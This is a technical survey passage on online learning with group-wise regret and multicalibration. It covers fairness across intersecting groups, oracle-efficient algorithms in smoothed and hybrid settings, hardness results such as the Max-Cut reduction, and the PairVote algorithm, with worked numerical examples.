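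The theory doesn't determine which arrangement works best in practice. Haghtalab and colleagues tested six multicalibration algorithms on three public data sets and measured the worst violation of the last round's predictor. On census data about incomes, a worst-case search paired with Optimistic Hedge, a variant of Hedge that anticipates the next loss, had a violation of zero on the training data but 0.047 on new data. Two copies of Optimistic Hedge playing each other had 0.007 on the training data and 0.027 on new data, although no theorem covers their last predictor. This suggests that the worst-case search can overfit. But on data from a bank's marketing campaign, the worst-case search did slightly better, with 0.018 against 0.020.

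Haghtalab and colleagues also apply the arrangement with two no-regret algorithms to group regret. One copy of Hedge chooses pairs and another chooses hypotheses. They need on the order of ln(|G||H|)/ε² examples for an average regret of ε, which is the best possible rate for finite classes. They don't need sleeping experts, but they assume that some random mixture of hypotheses, used with the same probabilities for everyone, is nearly optimal on every group at once.

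The example with 1,000 people violates this assumption. A mixture that follows "always yes" with probability p and "always no" otherwise has a regret of 600(1 − p) on A and 200p on B. The larger of the two is smallest at p = 0.75, where both are 150, or 15% of the population, however much data the program has. The vote doesn't need the assumption, because its probabilities depend on which groups the person belongs to. It can predict yes for members of A and no for people only in B, which makes no mistakes. Okoroafor keeps the vote when learning from a fixed data set, so the result for that setting holds for any population.

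## Why a very large family of groups makes the problem hard

A designer with 20 yes-or-no attributes might choose to protect only the 40 groups that fix one of them, such as women or smokers. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) shows that this can miss unfairness to groups defined by combinations of attributes. Suppose race and gender each split a population in half, independently, and a program approves exactly the black men and the white women. It approves 50% of men, women, black people and white people, but it rejects every black woman and every white man.

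A program can likewise have no regret on single-attribute groups but high regret on their intersections. Suppose the outcome is yes for exactly the black men and the white women, the program predicts by tossing a fair coin for each person, and H contains "always yes" and "always no". On each of the four single-attribute groups, both rules are wrong half the time, so the program's expected regret is zero. On each of the four intersections, one of the rules makes no mistakes, so the program's expected regret is half the size of the group.

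The natural remedy is to include every combination of attributes. Kearns and colleagues give the example of Facebook's 2017 hate speech policy, which protected any group defined by a combination of protected attributes. If the number of yes-or-no attributes is a, defining a group means fixing each attribute at yes, fixing it at no or leaving it free, so there are 3^a groups. Each person belongs to the 2^a groups in which every attribute is either free or fixed at that person's value. The last column of the table shows √(T_g log N), without constants, for a group of 10,000 members and 10,000 hypotheses.

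| Attributes | Groups | Groups per person | Logarithm of the number of groups | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 243 | 32 | 5.5 | 383 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 1,024 | 11 | 449 |
| 20 | 3.5 billion | 1.05 million | 22 | 558 |
| 30 | 206 trillion | 1.07 billion | 33 | 649 |

The regret bound grows slowly with the number of groups, so a larger family requires little extra data. The main difficulty is computation. With 20 attributes, there are about 35 trillion pairs of a group and a hypothesis, and storing AdaNormalHedge's two numbers for each pair would take about 560 terabytes.

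### What more groups cost in data

The logarithm can't be removed in general. Sun and colleagues prove this with an example in which people have m independent attributes, each held by half the population. Each attribute defines two groups, the people who have it and the people who don't, so there are 2m groups. H contains only "always yes" and "always no". One hidden attribute makes a yes slightly more likely for people who have it and slightly less likely for everyone else. A learner has to find this attribute to do well on its two groups, but by chance some irrelevant attributes will also seem to predict the outcome.

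In a sample of 10,000 people, a useless attribute matches the outcome 50% of the time, give or take half a percentage point. The luckiest of 1,000 such attributes will match about 51.6% of the time, and the luckiest of a million about 52.4%. A real attribute that matches 51% of the time is hard to pick out among them. Sun and colleagues show that for every learner there is a case where, with probability at least 1/4, the excess error on some group is at least

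(1/64) √(log(2|G|)/n_g)

where n_g is the expected number of the group's members in the data. The theorem is about fixed data sets, but it also limits online learners. When people arrive independently, averaging an online learner's predictors over the rounds gives a fixed predictor whose expected excess error on a group is at most the expected regret divided by n_g. An online learner with much lower regret would contradict the theorem.

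Okoroafor proves that even with unlimited computing time, a learner needs on the order of (d_G + d_H)/ε² examples, where d_G and d_H are the VC dimensions of the groups and the hypotheses. The proof assumes that G contains the whole population and the complement of each of its groups, and that H contains some rule and its opposite, such as "always yes" and "always no". The learner's regret against the rule "yes for members of g, no for everyone else" is its regret on g against "always yes" plus its regret on the complement against "always no". A learner with low regret on every group therefore does nearly as well as the best rule of this form. It has effectively learned G as a hypothesis class, which takes as much data as learning any other class of the same VC dimension.

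That dimension is at most 21 for the family with 20 attributes. To label d people in every possible way, a family needs at least 2^(d−1) groups that contain any given one of them, and each person here belongs to only 2^20 groups. The amount of data needed becomes a serious obstacle only for much richer families. Kearns and colleagues point out that if every set of people counted as a group, any imperfect program would be unfair to the set of people it misclassified.

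The choice of algorithm also affects how much data the learner needs. In the earlier example from Sun and colleagues, learning separately in each cell leaves an excess error of order √(|G|/n_g), which depends on the number of groups rather than its logarithm. If there are 1,000 cells of ten people and 55% of outcomes are yes everywhere, a majority vote within a cell, with ties broken at random, picks the wrong rule about 38% of the time and adds nearly four mistakes per hundred predictions.

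### Why most groups get a weak guarantee

Most groups in a large family are small. Suppose a million people arrive and the 20 attributes are independent and evenly split. A group that fixes j attributes has about 1,000,000/2^j members. About two thirds of the 3.5 billion groups fix 13 or more attributes, so each of these has about 122 members or fewer. With 10,000 hypotheses, the bound for a group of 122 is about 62 extra mistakes, which is more than the roughly 61 mistakes that coin tosses would produce in total.

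A better algorithm couldn't fully solve this, because data on people outside a group may give no information about which rule is best inside it. The earlier lower bound based on coin tosses then applies to the group alone. With 122 members and 10,000 unrelated rules, any learner has an expected regret of about 20. Kearns and colleagues allow for this in their definition of fairness, which multiplies the gap between a group's approval rate and the overall rate by the group's share of the population. A group with 1% of the population is therefore allowed a gap ten times as large as a group with 10%.

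The groups that remain after dropping the small ones are still hard to list. About 131 million groups fix nine attributes or fewer, and each has at least about 1,950 members.

### An oracle is not enough against an adversary

When the data are random, a learner with an optimization oracle doesn't need to list all N experts, because one call on about log N examples is enough to find a nearly best one. Hazan and Koren (2015), in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, prove that this doesn't carry over to an adversary. In a single step, their learner can look up any expert's loss on any move by the adversary, or call an oracle that returns the best expert for any weighted list of moves. Even so, no algorithm can guarantee an average regret below a certain constant unless its total running time is at least √N, up to logarithmic factors.

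The table applies these rates to pairs of a group and one of 10,000 hypotheses, leaving out constants.

| Attributes | Pairs (N) | Time online, with an oracle (√N) | Examples needed if data are random (ln N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.5 × 10^13 | 5.9 million | 31 |
| 40 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 350 billion | 53 |
| 60 | 4.2 × 10^32 | 2.1 × 10^16 | 75 |

At a billion steps per second, the last running time is about eight months. Hazan and Koren also give an algorithm that achieves a running time of order √N. It samples about √N experts at random and combines them with the experts that the oracle has recently returned as the best so far. But with 20 attributes, it needs about 590 million rounds to reach an average regret of 0.1, compared with about 3,100 for Hedge, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

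The lower bound comes from a search puzzle that Aldous studied in 1983. Each of the N corners of a high-dimensional cube has a hidden height, and every corner except the highest has a higher neighbor. The task is to determine whether the greatest height is even or odd. Repeatedly moving to a higher neighbor eventually reaches the top, but the path can be very long, and any method may have to look up about √N heights.

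Hazan and Koren turn this puzzle into a two-player game whose value depends on whether the greatest height is even or odd. If one player randomizes over several points, the other's best reply is the highest point among them and their neighbors, so the oracle only takes one step uphill. Two no-regret learners playing each other would approximate the game's value, which would solve the puzzle. They therefore can't be fast enough to do this in less time than the puzzle requires.

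The theorem rules out a fast algorithm that works for every set of experts, but particular sets can be easier. For example, the lists of symptoms described earlier have a small separator set that an oracle-based algorithm can use. The theorem bounds total running time, including the time needed to write out the data for each oracle call. *Regret-Oracle Complexity Tradeoffs in Agnostic Online Learning* (2026) notes that the theorem therefore doesn't give a lower bound on the number of calls.

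*Tradeoffs between Mistakes and ERM Oracle Calls* (2025) shows a limit on what a learner can do with oracle calls. It considers classes of rules that may be undefined for some inputs. For some of these classes, a learner that knows the class makes at most one mistake, provided some rule in the class is always right. A learner that can access the class only through finitely many oracle calls keeps making mistakes in a constant fraction of rounds.

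Hazan and Koren's experts can have arbitrary losses, but a similar bound holds for yes-or-no rules. Block, Dagan and colleagues (2022) show in *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* that an algorithm needs about √N time to guarantee a regret below T/200 for every class of N such rules. This bound also applies to groups, even if H contains only "always yes" and "always no", because a learner with low regret on every group is also an online learner for G, by the argument about groups and their complements. An oracle that searches over pairs doesn't help, because with two hypotheses each call to it is equivalent to two calls to an oracle for G. Algorithms for very large families therefore restrict the adversary. For example, Buzaglo and Hazan (2026) assume in *Oracle-Efficient Online Classification with Stochastic Inputs and Adversarial Outputs* that people arrive at random.

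### Finding a badly served group is itself a learning problem

These results assume that each oracle call is fast, but even finding one group that a program treats badly can be computationally hard. Kearns and colleagues prove this for approval rates and false positive rates.

Suppose a program approves 500 of 1,000 people, including 140 of the 200 members of some group. The group's approval rate is 70%, a gap of 20 percentage points above the overall rate. Guessing "approved" for every member and "rejected" for everyone else is right for 140 members and 440 of the 800 other people, or 58% of the time. Whenever a program approves half of all people, the accuracy of this guess is 50% plus twice the group's share of the population times its gap, which here is 50% + 2 × 0.2 × 20% = 58%.

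If a group has a large gap, weighted by its size, membership in it predicts the program's decisions. Finding such a group is equivalent to weak agnostic learning of G: finding a rule in G that does noticeably better than a coin toss whenever a good enough one exists. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can always do this for combinations of attributes or for groups defined by a linear threshold, such as everyone whose weighted sum of attributes exceeds some number. Auditing approval rates is equally hard.

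The same reasoning works for regret. Suppose a learner predicts yes for all T people, half of the outcomes are yes, and the rival rule is "always no". The learner's regret on a group is then r, the number of no outcomes minus the number of yes outcomes among its members. Guessing "no" for members and "yes" for everyone else is right for T/2 + r people. Finding a group with high regret therefore means finding a group whose membership predicts the outcomes.

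A learner might still keep regret low without being able to check that it has. It would then predict as well as the best rule built from G, but its predictor wouldn't have to be a member of G, so proofs that it is hard to find a good member of G don't directly apply.

These are also worst-case results. Kearns and colleagues stress that the equivalence holds for each data distribution separately, so if a heuristic such as logistic regression can learn G on a particular data set, it can also find badly treated groups there. They used linear regression this way on data about communities and crime to train classifiers whose false positive rates were roughly equal across all groups defined by a linear threshold on 18 attributes.

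### Searching for a group and a rule together

The group player has to find a group and a rival hypothesis at the same time. Deng and colleagues assume a pair oracle, an optimization oracle that searches over both jointly. Alternating between two simpler oracles is not guaranteed to find the best pair. The group oracle finds the group on which a fixed hypothesis beats the learner by the most, and the hypothesis oracle finds the best rule for the members of a fixed group. No step lowers the payoff, but the process can stop at a local optimum, where changing only the group or only the hypothesis doesn't help even though a different pair would be much better.

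Okoroafor proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can, in general, implement a pair oracle using the two separate oracles unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The proof uses Max-Cut, the problem of dividing a graph's vertices into two sides so that as many edges as possible run between them. Max-Cut is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would prove that P = NP.

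The best division of a triangle puts one vertex on its own and cuts two of the three edges. In the construction, a group is a choice of signs s₁, s₂, s₃, each +1 or −1, and a hypothesis is a choice of signs t₁, t₂, t₃, so there are eight of each. Okoroafor uses weighted examples, but the weights can be read as numbers of people. The triangle then has 54 people, and the learner tosses a coin for each of them.

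| People | Outcome | Member of the group | Hypothesis predicts yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 for each vertex i | yes | if s_i = 1 | if t_i = 1 |
| 4 for each vertex i | no | always | if t_i = 1 |
| 2 for each ordered pair of joined vertices (i, j) | no | if s_i = 1 | if t_j = 1 |
| 1 for each ordered pair of joined vertices (i, j) | yes | always | if t_j = 1 |

Among the group's members, the hypothesis's correct predictions minus its wrong ones come to

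4(s₁t₁ + s₂t₂ + s₃t₃) − (s₁t₂ + s₁t₃ + s₂t₁ + s₂t₃ + s₃t₁ + s₃t₂)

and the learner's expected regret is half of this. For fixed s, the terms containing t₁ add up to t₁(4s₁ − s₂ − s₃). The bracket always has the same sign as s₁, so the best choice is t₁ = s₁, and likewise for the other two. The best hypothesis therefore copies the group's signs, which makes the expression equal to

12 − 2(s₁s₂ + s₁s₃ + s₂s₃)

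If all three signs agree, no edge is cut and the value is 6. If one sign differs, two edges are cut and the value is 14. So the largest group regret is 7, and finding a pair that attains it solves Max-Cut for the triangle.

Each oracle's problem is easy, since its three signs can be set one at a time. But alternating between the oracles never changes the signs, whatever the starting point, because each oracle returns the signs it is given. For example, if the group starts with all signs equal to 1, the best hypothesis has the same signs, and so does the best group for that hypothesis, so the search ends at a regret of 3.

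The same construction works for any graph. With n vertices and E edges, the factor 4 becomes n + 1, and the largest value is

n(n + 1) − 2E + 4 × (the number of edges in the maximum cut)

A graph with 100 vertices gives 2^100 groups and as many hypotheses, but each separate oracle only has to set 100 signs. Allowing the pair oracle an error of up to 1 in this value wouldn't make its task easier, because cuts of different sizes give values at least 4 apart. Okoroafor compares the lemma to a 1992 result by Blum and Rivest. Finding one linear rule that fits the data perfectly is easy if such a rule exists, but they showed that finding two that fit when a yes requires both is NP-hard. The related problem of fitting a single predictor to data in which every group has its own perfect rule is also NP-hard.

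The lemma doesn't rule out a learner that never solves the joint problem, and such a learner exists even for the construction in the proof. The 54 people have only 18 different feature profiles, and a larger graph gives 2n + 4E profiles. A learner can run a separate copy of Hedge on each profile, choosing only between "always yes" and "always no". Each group is a set of profiles, so this gives low regret on every group without searching for a pair. It works only because there are few profiles. The method for people who belong to few groups doesn't apply here, because everyone belongs to at least half of the 2^n groups.

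An approximate search may be good enough in practice. Deng and colleagues mention a heuristic by Globus-Harris and colleagues that works well empirically, and the lemma doesn't rule out oracles with larger errors. Okoroafor leaves open whether, when people belong to many groups, a learner with only separate oracles can learn from as little data as one with a pair oracle.

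## Methods for families of groups too large to list

With a pair oracle, the group player doesn't have to list the groups, but the hardness results rule out a fast method that works for every family of groups and every sequence of people. The known methods therefore rely on assumptions about who arrives. Most still let an adversary choose the outcomes, which suits a lender whose applicants are similar every year while their repayments depend on the economy.

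The rules "yes if income is above c" show why it helps to restrict who arrives. With incomes scaled to lie between 0 and 1, an adversary sends a person with an income of 0.5 and tosses a coin for the outcome. If the outcome is yes, the next person has an income of 0.25, and if it is no, 0.75. Each later income is halfway between the highest income that got a no and the lowest that got a yes. Every learner is wrong half the time on average, yet some c fits all the outcomes, so the expected regret is T/2. This strategy works only if the adversary can choose each new income from an ever narrower range. *Oracle-efficient Hybrid Learning with Constrained Adversaries* (Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim, 2026) gives these rules as an example of a class that is easy to learn from random data and impossible to learn against an adversary.

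### Smoothed inputs

The smoothed setting starts with a base distribution over people, such as the mix of patients in a hospital's records. In each round, the adversary picks a distribution for the next person, possibly based on everything that has happened so far. Under this distribution, no kind of person may be more than 1/σ times as likely as under the base distribution, but the outcome is unrestricted.

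With σ = 1, people are independent draws from the base distribution. With σ = 0.01, a group that makes up 0.1% of the base distribution can make up at most 10% of arrivals. In the income example, suppose the base distribution is uniform. After seven halvings, the undecided range has a base probability of 1/128, so the next person falls in it with probability at most 100/128. After 14 halvings, the limit is 0.6%, so the adversary can rarely place the next person in that range.

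Deng and colleagues built the first algorithm for this setting that lists neither groups nor hypotheses. Its group player is a form of follow-the-perturbed-leader that Block, Dagan and colleagues had designed for a single class without groups. Each round goes as follows:

1. The group player draws n invented people z_1, …, z_n from the base distribution and gives each one a random weight γ_j from the standard normal distribution.
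2. It asks the pair oracle for the pair (g, h) that maximizes the payoff on past rounds plus noise:

   Σ u_s(g, h) + (η/√n) Σ γ_j g(z_j) h(z_j)

The first sum runs over the past rounds and the second over the invented people. Here h(z) is 1 for yes and −1 for no, and η sets the strength of the noise.
3. It repeats these two steps M times with fresh noise, which gives M pairs.
4. The hypothesis player calls an oracle for H twice, to check whether any hypothesis predicts yes for the person who has arrived and whether any predicts no.
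5. It treats the M pairs as the group player's distribution, solves the small linear program described earlier and draws a prediction.
6. The outcome is revealed, and the round is added to the past data.

The repetition in step 3 is necessary because each oracle call returns only one pair, while the hypothesis player has to respond to a distribution over pairs. That distribution is defined only implicitly, by the probability that the oracle returns each pair once the noise is added. Drawing M pairs gives an estimate of it.

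The noise comes from invented people because giving each pair its own random number would require listing the pairs. A pair's total noise has a standard deviation of about η times the square root of its group's share of the base distribution. Two pairs that treat nearly everyone alike receive nearly the same noise. The noise then can't separate them, but it matters little which one the oracle returns.

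If G and H each have a VC dimension of at most d, the expected regret on each group is of order

√(dT log T / σ)

A σ of 0.01 therefore multiplies the bound by √100 = 10. Deng and colleagues remark that a different kind of noise, from work by Haghtalab and others, would reduce this factor to about 3.2, because the bound would depend on the fourth root of 1/σ instead of the square root. The table shows both versions for d = 20 and a million rounds. It omits constants and the logarithm, and including the logarithm would multiply every entry by 3.7.

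| σ | Largest possible share of arrivals for a group with 0.1% of the base distribution | Bound with √(1/σ) | Bound with the other noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 14,100 | 8,000 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 44,700 | 14,100 |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 447,000 | 44,700 |

With σ = 0.01, the first version allows between four and five extra mistakes per hundred people. Reducing that to the level for σ = 1 would take a hundred times as many rounds.

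The theorem's settings, n = T/√σ, η = √(T log(T/σ)/σ) and M slightly above T, require a lot of computation. For a million rounds and σ = 0.01, the program makes nearly three million oracle calls per round, and each call involves ten million invented people, each with about 14 times the weight of a real person. These are worst-case settings. Smaller ones may well work in practice, but no theorem covers them.

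The oracle also has to be almost exact. If its answers fall short of the best possible total by α, the regret bound grows by αT. An α of 0.001 adds 1,000 to the bound over a million rounds. If the oracle misses the best pair by a single mistake, α is 1 and the bound is useless.

Another assumption is that the program can sample from the base distribution. A hospital could use its past records, but these are only a sample. Smoothness also rules out any kind of patient who has zero probability under the base distribution, so a new disease would violate smoothness however small σ was.

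The theorem also bounds the expected regret of each group separately, so it does not rule out high regret on some group in every run. Suppose a learner picked one of 1,000 groups at random in each run and had a regret of 100,000 on that group and none on the others. Its expected regret on each group would be only 100. This limitation matters more when the family contains billions of groups.

### People from a list known in advance

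An insurer that scores its existing customers every month has a list of the N feature profiles that can appear, as in one of the two classification settings described earlier. In each round, the adversary may choose any profile on the list and any outcome. The method needs no base distribution.

Deng and colleagues keep the same game and change only the noise. They generate it with a perturbation matrix, a device from earlier work on follow-the-perturbed-leader. The matrix has one row for each pair of a group and a hypothesis, and one column for each combination of a listed profile, a prediction and an outcome, giving 4N columns. Each entry is the pair's payoff for that combination. The group player draws one random number per column, and a pair's noise is the sum of these numbers weighted by the entries in its row.

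With 1,000 profiles, 4,000 random numbers produce noise for all 35 trillion pairs in the earlier example with 20 attributes. Each column of the matrix corresponds to one invented example, so instead of writing out the matrix, the program passes 4,000 weighted examples to the pair oracle along with the past data.

The matrix also keeps the group player's choices stable. Any real round matches one of the columns, so raising or lowering that column's random number by 1 has the same effect on every pair's total as the round itself. The random numbers come from a distribution under which such a shift changes probabilities by only a small factor, so one more round can't change any pair's chance of being chosen by much. This argument requires a list of profiles, because without one a new person might not match any column.

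When N is at least ln(|G||H|), the published bound on each group's expected regret is of order

√T_g × (N ln(|G||H|))^(1/4)

For 1,000 profiles and the 35 trillion pairs, this is about 1,330 for a group with 10,000 appearances.

There is a gap in the proof, however, at least in the version of June 2024. It applies a theorem about losses between 0 and 1 to the payoffs, which can be as low as −1. The argument proves too much. If the family contained a group that never appears, the same steps would keep the regret on the whole population below a fixed number however long the process ran, and coin-toss outcomes make that impossible. Rescaling the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 repairs the proof, but a pair then has a loss of 1/2 whenever its group is absent, and the bound becomes

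√T × (N ln(|G||H|))^(1/4)

For a million rounds, this bound is about 13,300 for every group, more than the 10,000 appearances in the example. The √T_g version may still be true, but it needs a different proof.

A simpler method has a valid bound that is smaller for smaller groups. It runs a separate copy of Hedge on each profile, as in the Max-Cut example. If a group contains N_g of the profiles, its regret is of order √(N_g T_g), for any family of groups and any H. For a group with 10,000 appearances from 20 profiles, that is about 450. The method needs no oracle and works well on groups whose members return often, but it learns nothing useful if nobody returns. On the whole population its bound is about 31,600, so the oracle method is better there.

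### Independent people, arbitrary outcomes

Often the program has neither a list nor a base distribution to sample from, but can reasonably treat people as independent draws from one unknown population. Outcomes may still be adversarial. Learning theorists call this the hybrid setting.

When every person is drawn from the same fixed population, the problem is in principle the smoothed setting with σ = 1 and that population as the base distribution. But the smoothed algorithm would need trillions of extra people from the population to use as invented examples, and the program sees only one person per round.

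Deng and colleagues also gave a method without invented people. In every round it reruns the batch algorithm ListUpdate on all past data and uses the resulting predictor. After n people the predictor's excess error is of order (d/n)^(1/3), which adds up to regret of order d^(1/3) T^(2/3) over T rounds. The guarantee requires the outcomes to be random as well, and their relation to people's features to stay the same throughout, so it doesn't cover the lender in a changing economy.

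For adversarial outcomes, the best result with an oracle was weaker, even without groups. Wu and others reached T^(3/4) regret in 2024, according to Okoroafor and colleagues. In March 2026, Okoroafor and colleagues improved this to √T, provided that the outcomes follow rules from a known class. The adversary may change the rule in every round, but it must pick the rule before it sees the person. For example, people might default when their income is below a cutoff that moves with interest rates. The regret depends on how rich the class of rules is, and if any rule is possible, the theorem gives no guarantee.

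Buzaglo and Hazan removed that condition in October 2026, in *Oracle-Efficient Online Classification with Stochastic Inputs and Adversarial Outputs*. In each round, their algorithm draws a normally distributed random number for every past person and adds it to the difference between that person's loss from a yes and their loss from a no. It then makes one oracle call to find the hypothesis with the smallest total loss on the altered data, and uses that hypothesis for the new person. The algorithm needs no invented people, because the past people are a sample from the right population.

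The random numbers have a standard deviation of 4√(ln T), or about 15 for a million rounds, while the real difference for each person is at most 1. This noise still averages out over enough people. Suppose two rules disagree about a million people and one is right about 60% of them. That rule makes 200,000 fewer mistakes, and the noise in the comparison has a standard deviation of about 15,000. If they disagree about only 10,000 people, the better rule makes 2,000 fewer mistakes and the standard deviation is about 1,500, so the worse rule still has a reasonable chance of being chosen.

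The proof uses the rules whose altered loss is close to the smallest. If these rules all agree about the next person, it doesn't matter which one the oracle returns, so regret arises mainly from people they disagree about. After n rounds with N hypotheses, the near-best rules disagree about at most roughly 2√(n ln N) of the n past people on average. With 10,000 hypotheses, that is about 600 of the first 10,000 people, or 6%, and about 6,000 of the first million, or 0.6%. If the same shares hold for new people, adding them up over T rounds gives a regret of order √(T ln N).

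The hard step is to show that they do hold for new people. An adversary chose the past outcomes after seeing the past people, and the near-best rules depend on those outcomes, so the past people are not a fair sample for judging the rules. Buzaglo and Hazan set aside some past people about whom all the near-best rules agree, even though the noise pushes against the leading rule's prediction by more than the real losses could offset. The other past people are enough to identify the near-best rules, and the noise masks most of what the adversary's choices for those others could reveal about the people set aside, who can therefore serve as something like a fresh sample. For an infinite class, the VC dimension replaces ln N, and the expected regret is of order √(T × VC(H)) up to logarithms.

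Over a million rounds, and leaving out logarithms and the dependence on d, the three rates compare as follows:

| Rate | Regret over 1,000,000 rounds | Per hundred people |
|---|---|---|
| T^(3/4) | 31,600 | 3.2 |
| T^(2/3) | 10,000 | 1 |
| √T | 1,000 | 0.1 |

The new bound contains a factor of (ln T)², which is about 190 for a million rounds. With equal constants, the bound would drop below T^(2/3) only after about 10^20 rounds. The theorem therefore shows which rate is possible but doesn't guarantee fewer mistakes at any realistic scale. The extra logarithms may come from the proof rather than the algorithm, and experiments would be a better guide to that than the bound.

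### PairVote

Buzaglo and Hazan's result covers a single class of yes-or-no rules. Later the same month, Okoroafor extended it to groups with PairVote, an algorithm that uses Buzaglo and Hazan's learner as the group player.

Their learner requires a payoff that depends on one yes-or-no value, but the payoff of a pair depends on both whether the person is in the group and what the hypothesis predicts. A pair therefore has four possible outputs: "in, yes", "in, no", "out, yes" and "out, no". After each round, PairVote draws one of the four at random and attaches it to the person as a symbol. Each pair then becomes a single function, which is +1 if the pair's output equals the symbol and −1 otherwise. The feedback for a function is its value times the payoff that the drawn output would have earned in that round.

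Suppose the program predicted no and the outcome was yes. A pair with the output "in, yes" would have made one fewer mistake than the program, and every other output has a payoff of zero.

| Symbol drawn | Payoff of that output | Feedback for a pair with output "in, yes" | Feedback for a pair with output "in, no" | Feedback for a pair with output "out, yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in, yes | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
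| in, no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| out, yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| out, no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 |

The pairs' real payoffs are 1, 0 and 0. The average feedback for each pair is half its payoff, minus 1/4. The 1/4 is the same for every pair, so it cancels when the learner compares them. This works for any outcome and any loss between 0 and 1, although the constant changes from round to round. Low regret over these functions therefore implies low regret over pairs.

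A round of PairVote goes like this:

1. Before the person arrives, the group player draws M pairs. For each one, it adds fresh normal noise to all the past feedback and calls the pair oracle once.
2. The features arrive. The program picks a random pair among those whose group contains the person and copies its prediction. If there is none, it predicts yes.
3. The outcome comes to light. The program draws a random symbol and stores it with the person's features and the payoff for that symbol.

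Step 2 is the vote described earlier, which keeps the group player's expected payoff near zero. If M = T, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret on all groups at once is at most of order √(T(d + ln(1/δ))), ignoring other logarithmic factors. Here d is the sum of the VC dimensions of G and H. For the family with 20 attributes and 10,000 hypotheses, d is at most 34, and √(dT) is about 5,800 over a million rounds. Reducing the chance of failure δ from 10% to 0.1% raises √(T(d + ln(1/δ))) by only about 6%.

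A guarantee that holds for all groups at once rules out a learner that does badly on one random group in each run. Okoroafor derives this guarantee from a version of Buzaglo and Hazan's theorem that holds with high probability instead of on average. The proof of that version is in a companion manuscript. PairVote also works with a less accurate oracle than the smoothed algorithm does. If the oracle's answer falls short of the best total by up to 1, only the constants in the guarantee change.

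With M = T, a million rounds still require about a trillion oracle calls, which would take more than 30 years at a millisecond each. M is this large because the proof's error bound includes a term of about 1/√M per round for using M pairs instead of the full distribution.

Far fewer draws seem to be enough. If at least one drawn group contains the person, the copied prediction has the same probabilities as a vote over the full distribution, so its expected payoff is zero. An error can arise only if no drawn group contains the person. This happens with probability (1 − W)^M, where M is the number of draws and W is the probability that a single drawn group contains the person. The expected payoff in that case is at most W, so the case adds at most W(1 − W)^M per round, which is never more than about 0.37/M. With M = 1,000, this adds at most about 370 to the expected regret over a million rounds,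 and the number of calls falls from a trillion to a billion. The calculation requires that outcomes don't depend on which pairs the program drew, which is reasonable if nobody outside can see them.

A less obvious problem is that, in each call, the oracle must find the exact best fit to data that are mostly noise. With noise of size 15 on payoffs of at most 1, almost half of the altered examples have the wrong sign. The success of heuristics on real data, the usual defence of oracles, is weak evidence that they can solve this problem. The smoothed algorithm has the same difficulty, since its invented people far outweigh the real ones.

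### When each person belongs to few groups

Some families contain too many groups to list, even though each person belongs to only a few. In a hierarchy of country, region, district, hospital and ward, there may be any number of wards, but each patient belongs to only five groups. Okoroafor's method for such families requires only an oracle for hypotheses and a way to list each person's groups.

If everyone belongs to at most k groups, the groups' shares of the population add up to at most k. So at most k/ε groups can have a share of ε or more, even in an infinite family. With k = 5 and ε = 1%, that is 500 groups. If the aim is to keep each group's excess error, as a share of the whole population, below ε, the smaller groups need no attention, because a group's excess error measured this way can't exceed the group's share of the population.

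For a fixed data set, the method has three steps:

1. Take a sample of people, list the groups of each one, and keep every group that contains at least a fraction ε/2 of the sample. In the hospital example, about 8,200 people are enough to find all the groups with a share of at least 1%, with 95% confidence.
2. Call the oracle once for each remaining group, to find the best hypothesis for its members.
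3. Combine these hypotheses on fresh data with a sleeping-experts algorithm, and average the resulting predictors over the rounds.

The method never searches for a group and a hypothesis together, so the hardness of the pair oracle doesn't matter. With probability at least 1 − δ, it reaches error ε using (d_H + ln(k/δ))/ε² examples, up to constants and logarithmic factors, where d_H is the VC dimension of H. If every group has a hypothesis that is always right about its members, a variant needs about (d_H + ln(k/δ))/ε examples. The table uses d_H = 20, ε = 1% and δ = 5%.

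| Family | Groups per person (k) | Examples in general | Examples if every group has a perfect rule | Maximum oracle calls (2k/ε) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-level hierarchy | 5 | 246,000 | 2,460 | 1,000 |
| Combinations of 20 attributes | 1.05 million | 369,000 | 3,690 | 210 million |

The method is very practical for hierarchies, but combinations of 20 attributes require so many oracle calls that it is barely feasible. It doesn't apply to groups defined by a linear threshold, because each person belongs to infinitely many such groups.

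Okoroafor's bounds here are for fixed data, but a similar idea works online. The program can use the method of Acharya and colleagues, with one learner per group, and create a group's learner only when its first member arrives. At most kT groups ever appear, and AdaNormalHedge's bound depends only on the number of experts seen so far. If people are independent draws, so are the members of each group, and Buzaglo and Hazan's algorithm can be the learner for each one. Combining the two guarantees gives an expected regret on group g of order

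√(T_g d_H) + √(T_g ln(kT))

up to logarithms, with at most k calls per round to an oracle for H. In the hierarchy, with d_H = 20 and a million rounds, this is about 840 for a group of 10,000. Neither paper states this bound, but it follows from their theorems. It depends on T_g instead of T, and it covers infinite families and adversarial outcomes.

### What is missing

When people belong to many groups, the regret bounds for infinite classes depend on T rather than T_g. For a group of 10,000 in a population of a million, PairVote's bound of √(dT) is about 5,800, more than half the group's size, while √(dT_g) would be about 580. Deng and colleagues leave open whether an oracle-based algorithm can achieve regret that grows more slowly than T_g when both classes are infinite. Okoroafor asks the corresponding question for fixed data. To guarantee a given error per member on groups that make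 up at least a share γ of the population, the pair-oracle method needs data proportional to 1/γ², while methods that list all the pairs need data proportional to only 1/γ. For groups with 1% of the population, the pair-oracle method therefore needs a hundred times as much data.

Giving each group its own learning rate worked for listed pairs but has no obvious counterpart here. An oracle call adds noise of one fixed strength to each example, and that strength has to work for both large and small groups.

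Okoroafor also asks whether the number of oracle calls can be reduced, and whether separate oracles for groups and hypotheses can be enough under weaker assumptions than each person belonging to few groups. Someone building a system today would probably want to check first whether the family can be cut down to one where each person belongs to few groups, since that case doesn't need the pair oracle.

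The table summarizes the online methods, omitting constants and logarithms of T. Here d stands for the VC dimensions of the two classes, which some theorems add together and others bound separately.

| Assumption about people | Outcomes | Oracle | Regret on group g | Oracle calls per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
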